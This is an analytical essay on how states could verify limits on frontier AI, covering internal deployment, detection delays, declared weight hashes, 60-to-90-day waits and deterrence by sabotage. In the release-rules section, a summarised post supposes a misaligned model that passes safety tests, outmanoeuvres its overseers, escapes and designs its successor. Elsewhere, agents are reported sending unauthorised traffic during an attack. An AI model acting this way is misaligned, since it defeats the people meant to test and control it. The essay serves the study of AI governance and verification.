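A state that promises not to release a certain kind of model can still train, store and use it. It could also cheat by quietly giving the model to its armed forces or a few trusted companies. Baker and colleagues list disinformation operations, cyberattacks and unsafe research among the large-scale uses that a check of public products would miss.

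A capability ceiling covers internal models too, but the other party can test only the public ones. A developer could sell a model just below the ceiling while its staff used one well above it. The public model's scores might also mislead, because a dishonest developer could recognise a foreign tester by its questions or internet address and rig the answers. If the developer lets the other party test an internal model, that party has to make sure it is testing the right one. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the tests on hardware that can prove it is using the same code and weights that the company uses in its daily work.

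A limit on training is easier to check, because a frontier training run occupies thousands of chips for months and inspectors can count chips. But the limit does not cover models that already exist. A company could finish a large run the day before the agreement took effect, keep the model internal, and comply from then on. The parties would therefore need to declare their unreleased models at the start. Scher and Thiergart also expect that agreements may eventually have to cover post-training and the running of finished models, which use fewer chips or use them in ways that are harder to identify.

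The limit on building successors is the hardest to check because a breach can look like ordinary work. For example, a researcher could ask a permitted model to fix some training code, and no sign of it would be visible from outside the building. An auditor would have to examine the model's work and decide whether it counted as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks this is feasible with some trial and error. It would like to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies exploited them. A rival state would probably first notice a breach when the next models were better than expected, but more chips or a clever idea could also explain the improvement.

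### Breaches that stay inside

Baker and colleagues start with declarations in which each party confidentially reports its large groups of chips and what it uses them for. The other party must then check that the reports are accurate, that the reported uses comply with the rules, and that no one is using known or hidden chips for anything else. A cheat needs to get past only the weakest of these checks. If inspectors would catch 90% of false reports but only 30% of hidden data centres, a rational cheat would build a hidden data centre, and the system would have about a 30% chance of catching it.

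Their methods cover thousands of chips working for months, so a small team using a forbidden model might escape detection. Power meters would miss it because the power used would fall within their measurement error. Whistleblowers and interviews are also unreliable, since few people would need to know about the work. Baker and colleagues think that security features inside the chips, or devices that record the data passing between them, might detect small-scale use, but both need years of development. Scher and Thiergart see the main difficulty as knowing about every running copy of a model. They would use strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre and then monitor it closely.

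A breach confined to internal use affects the rest of society later than a release would. Criminals cannot use the model, and employers cannot replace workers with it, until the developer releases it, someone steals it, or the developer builds something else with it. If the other party finds out, it may therefore have time to respond before the breach does much harm. This delay offers less protection against military uses, because a state can attack a rival's networks with a model that it never releases. METR adds that storing a powerful model's weights is itself a risk, because someone may steal them.

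### How much progress a breach buys

The harm from a hidden breach depends on how long it lasts and how quickly the developer advances in that time:

progress before discovery = detection delay × research speed

Speed one is the pace of progress without help from AI. If cheating takes six months to discover, the cheating party makes six months of ordinary progress at speed one and 12 months at speed two. If the other party has stopped its own research, the cheating party gains all of that progress on it. If the other party continues at speed one, the cheating party gains nothing at speed one and six months at speed two.

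The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months. A verification system that finds breaches within six months could be adequate at speed one but useless at speed two, because six months at speed two would allow twelve months of hidden progress, which is more than the entire lead. To limit the loss to three months of progress, the parties would have to discover a breach within three months at speed one, or six weeks at speed two.

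A breach can continue after the first sign of it appears. Baker and colleagues recommend responding to ambiguous evidence with increasingly forceful steps: ask for clarification, investigate, demand closer inspection, and then demand that the suspect chips stop working temporarily. If these steps take two months after a six-month delay, a project at speed two gains 16 months of progress. But a hidden project may have fewer chips and staff than an open one, so its speed could be below one even with AI's help.

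Detection can be slow even for people with full access. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic from the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack in May, but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A foreign inspector with less access should not expect to detect such activity any sooner.

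### The evidence on research speed in 2026

The three leading American developers have given different impressions of how much AI speeds up their research. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of effort from agents for each human workday, and by October it was getting 5.7. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI believes agents are "meaningfully accelerating" its research, but warns that overall progress will probably grow more slowly than these measures of labour.

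For example, suppose agents do half of the research work four times as fast, while the other half still waits for people or chips. The whole project then takes 62.5% of the old time (50% + 12.5%), making it 1.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents would only double the project's speed.

Anthropic said in September that AI had not yet caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. That same month, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Both statements can be true if progress is less than twice as fast as before, or if much of the acceleration comes from additional chips.

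Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but people still steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes, and the laboratory's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. But Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the laboratory, said in an interview published on 29 November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International.

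Part of the conflict arises because OpenAI counts work done by agents, whereas Google's index tracks the resulting models. AI may be contributing even if the index is steady, because each advance may be harder to find than the last. AI's help could be keeping progress from slowing, as Anthropic believes of its own recent models. Speeds between one and two are consistent with most of what the companies have disclosed. But these disclosures describe the recent past, and a developer hiding a breach might be using a better model than any they cover.

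### When release triggers the rules

Suppose a law requires 60 days of government testing before a company releases a model but none before its staff use it. The company can immediately use the finished model to help develop its successor. By release day, it has made two months of progress at the normal pace, or four months' worth at twice that pace, while the public is still using the older model. The company could also avoid the tests by never releasing the model.

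If an international agreement requires foreign inspections whenever a developer releases a strong model, the developer has a new reason not to release one. If it withholds the model, the rival state loses the products it was using to judge compliance. Baker and colleagues' main example is a rule that states may widely deploy powerful models only after evaluating their risks. A developer could comply with that rule indefinitely by using the models only internally.

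*Beware delaying public deployment*, from the AI Futures Project, argues against delaying release unless development and internal use also slow down. In its account of how a dangerous model could arise, a company uses one model internally to build a stronger one, then releases the stronger model or uses it to repeat the cycle. A catastrophe might happen only after a release, but the model's aims come from the earlier internal work. Safety tests at release would be too late if a misaligned model had already designed its successor.

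According to the post, a company is unlikely to keep such a model from the public for long. The model might appear safe in tests or outmanoeuvre the people who wanted to withhold it. Competition would push the company to release something so useful, and the model might escape or be stolen. Limited release to selected partners would help society prepare, but the post argues that it would bring only a small part of the benefit of full release.

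The main counterargument is that delaying release gives defenders time. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, it let organisations that maintain important software use the model before attackers could. The post concedes that keeping a large gap between internal and public models may be the best short-term strategy against misuse, because it keeps defenders ahead. This would cost companies a great deal of revenue and require discipline. Society could also be less prepared for a later, sudden release of much stronger models than for a series of small steps. According to the post, delay should reduce misuse in the near term, has uncertain effects over the next one to five years, and is probably harmful after that.

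Whether to withhold a model may also depend on the type of danger. Defence is probably harder in biology than in cybersecurity, but developers can block dangerous biological requests without hindering defenders much, which weakens the case for withholding a whole model because of its biological knowledge. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders use the same skills, which strengthens the case for giving defenders early access.

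Liability poses a similar problem. The post raises the concern that making companies pay for serious harm would delay releases but not internal use, which rarely harms outsiders directly. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei opposes any weakening of existing liability but wants it to supplement regulation rather than replace it. Liability would do less to encourage secrecy if separate rules applied to internal use.

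The two arguments conflict less if a company delays internal research use along with release. Defenders then get time, and the company does not use that time to race ahead. A foreign government would still have to verify the internal delay, and public releases would not help it do so.

### Checks that begin before release

One remedy is for obligations to start when a company begins training a model or first uses it internally. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes legislation that would require companies to assess the risks each time they started training or internally deploying a new frontier model, and would let the government block internal use as well as release. Companies could then no longer avoid the obligations by keeping a model internal, but a foreign government would still not see when training or internal use began.

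With declarations of internal models, a verifier would know what to look for. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers give an auditor a hash of each saved version of a model before using it. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the model's exact weights. Changing a single weight changes the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the weights from it. If the developer later shows the auditor the weights, the auditor can use the hash to confirm that this exact version existed when the hash was submitted. The auditor cannot use hashes to detect a version for which the developer never submitted one.

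Assessments on a fixed schedule, as opposed to before each launch, can catch some of those. If they happen every *T* months and each has probability *q* of finding an existing breach,

average detection delay = *T* × (1/*q* − 1/2)

METR began its two 2026 exercises about six months apart. Assessments at that interval would find a breach after three months on average if they never missed it, and after nine months if they missed it half the time. At speed two, a developer would make 18 months of progress in those nine months. A developer that knew the dates could also begin a breach just after an assessment, or suspend it during the next one.

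Resident evaluators, who work inside the company all year, remove these gaps. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, and the company has begun working with them. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same, and point out that outsiders at most laboratories can ask questions, give warnings or publish, but cannot stop anything. This limitation matters less for verification, because a state mainly needs to learn of a breach and can then respond itself. A more serious problem is that the company might keep a sensitive project away from the evaluators.

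Employees may know about such a project. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say their success depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal those people are. If each person who knows has an independent 1% chance of reporting the breach within a year, the chance of at least one report is 87% when 200 people know, but less than 10% when ten do. A big covert training run is therefore much more likely to be reported than a small team's use of a forbidden model. Under an international agreement, employees might also be informing on their own government, and would have little reason to trust its promise of protection. Employees interviewed by foreign inspectors would face the same problem.

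These remedies compensate for one another's weaknesses. Evaluators can check the models they see in use against the list of filed hashes, and employees can report models missing from that list. None of these remedies would reveal a separate programme in a building whose existence the state denied, so the parties would still need to track chips.

### Amodei's 60 to 90 day wait

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes that a company that trains a model with "significantly greater capabilities" wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for its own models as an experiment. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Parekh (2026) reported in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*.

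Two analyses estimate how much time this would gain. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimates, assuming that a 60- to 90-day rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model of AI progress to estimate the delay to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability).

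| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

The delays are short because researchers keep using the best model that has completed its wait, which is only slightly worse than the new one. The delays can still add up to more than a single wait, because each new model has its own. Lifland estimates that the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since other research continues, but thinks this figure is a little too low. The two analyses are not independent evidence, because both rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling.

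Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer inadequate and supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once AI begins improving itself rapidly. Six 14-day waits total 84 days. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and neither this total nor the models come close to that.

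Fourteen days is also short for testing. It contains ten business days, half the time that is appropriate for most evaluations under the EU's code. METR's active work on GPT-5 took three weeks, according to miclchen. Testers could start earlier on unfinished versions, but some problems appear only when models work for a long time or in large groups. For that reason, annawang would let the wait grow from ten days to as many as 90. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that laboratories publish both how long they take to build a system and how long they take to check it, which would show whether a fixed wait was becoming too short.

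A company might also avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. If the rule applies only to a model at least three index points better than its predecessor, a developer that gains one point at a time never triggers it. annawang prevents this by comparing each version with the last model that completed its wait, so the third one-point step would trigger the rule. Versions saved during training would also have to wait if they were substantially more capable than that model. This matters for Anthropic's experiment because its 14 days begin after training, and Anthropic staff have previously used snapshots of a model before training ended.

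### What a foreign party would need to see

Release dates would be a poor check on a rule that developers wait 60 days before using a new model to improve other models. If the rule had applied to Mythos Preview from 24 February, when internal use began, the wait would have ended on 25 April. Selected partners received the model on 7 April, 18 days before Anthropic's researchers would have been allowed to use it to improve other models. A foreign government would have known that the model existed, but not what the researchers were doing with it. It would have learned nothing from release dates about Model 2, which Anthropic did not plan to release.

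A longer wait would make released products more useful as evidence. The AI Futures Project suggests that AI research should use only models that finished training at least nine months ago. Most would be public by then, so a foreign government could test the tools its rival's researchers were allowed to use. If the rival then solved research problems that those tools could not, the government would have grounds to investigate, although human researchers might have supplied the missing ideas. After a wait of 60 to 90 days, many research models would still be unreleased.

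To verify the shorter wait directly, a foreign party would need several kinds of evidence, each of which exposes something.

| Evidence | Why the party needs it | What it exposes | How to limit the exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes and filing dates | To know when each wait began | How often the company produces new versions | A joint auditor holds the dates |
| Capability scores | To know whether the wait applies | The size of the internal lead | Agreed tests return only a pass or fail |
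| Records of models used in research | To see whether a waiting model helped | Research plans, code and training methods | Evaluators read them on site and report only breaches |
| A list of large groups of chips | To rule out a second, undeclared programme | Total capacity and locations | Inspectors keep the list confidential |

Research records are the most sensitive of these. An evaluator who can tell whether a model helped improve its successor will probably also learn how the company improves models, and will keep that knowledge after leaving the documents behind. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union admitted each other's inspectors to missile sites, but the inspectors did not learn how to build better missiles by counting them. The AI Futures Project expects the United States and China to have more trouble agreeing on auditors than the US government would have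 choosing them for its own companies.

Confidential computing, a security feature of some AI chips, lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither can see in full. A foreign government could use it to run secret test questions on a company's secret model, with only the result revealed. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions would withstand attacks by a determined state. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security technology.

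A rule about how companies divide their computing would expose less. The AI Futures Project proposes that at least 70% of a company's computing should serve outside customers, and perhaps 25% should go to published safety research. Auditors would count chip-hours instead of judging the purpose of each experiment. Unlike a rule triggered by release, this one would reward companies for serving customers. Anthropic, which used less than a third of its computing for customers in the first half of 2026, would have to change drastically. The proposal also bans training on data from customers' use and buying AI-generated data from outside firms, because companies could use either to cheat. A state could still evade the rule by using undeclared chips.

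As an extreme case, the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* has both countries publish all their AI research. This would make verification easier and remove much of the incentive to steal secrets. The leading country would also give away its methods, which the project considers more acceptable under an international deal than if the United States did so alone.

Neither government is close to accepting such access. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls, but he considers the more ambitious forms of global agreement unlikely, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Lifland thinks international coordination is probably necessary, because making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, much longer than the American lead. Amodei welcomes the hotline that the White House has established with China for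 reporting incidents, but it can't replace verification because it helps only when a government wants to report something.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Governments that cannot agree on inspections might rely on threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state appears to be making a bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin by covertly interfering with training, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. Each state would refrain from making such a bid because it expected its rivals to sabotage it. Baker and colleagues cite the proposal among possible responses to a broken agreement, and hope that the threat would make the attacks unnecessary.

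The threat works only if rivals notice the project in time. A state that watched only public models might discover a decisive advance only after the developer had used it. Physical evidence would give earlier warning of a bid that required enormous new data centres, and spies might provide other evidence. But a developer could improve its training methods using existing chips, with no visible change in power use, just as OpenAI's total computing barely changed when it restricted work on Astra.

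False alarms are as dangerous as missed warnings. The Chinese version of November's Axios article reported internal debates as a confirmed loss of control, and a report like that might persuade a nervous government to attack. A government that measured its rival's lead from public models could also mistake an ordinary release for a sudden leap. If an agreement provided for inspectors, the government could ask to see the model before acting. With deterrence alone, it would have to choose between acting on uncertain evidence and waiting while its rival might be advancing at twice the normal speed.

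Sabotage may also fail to remove the advantage. An attack on a training run can delay a developer by months, but an attack on a data centre does not destroy a finished model if copies of its weights exist elsewhere, and the attacker could not easily tell whether any did. Fear of attack would encourage states to disperse their chips and hide their best models, which would make later estimates of their capability less accurate.

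Inspections and threats can also interfere with each other, because the list of data centres that inspectors need would help a state choose targets. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union shared the locations of nuclear weapon bases even though this also exposed them to attack, so this danger need not prevent an agreement. An agreement that slowed AI research would leave many chips free for other uses, and both sides could return them to research at once if the agreement collapsed. *AI 2040* therefore includes a plan for "mutually assured compute destruction", meant to stop either side from racing ahead with the accumulated chips.
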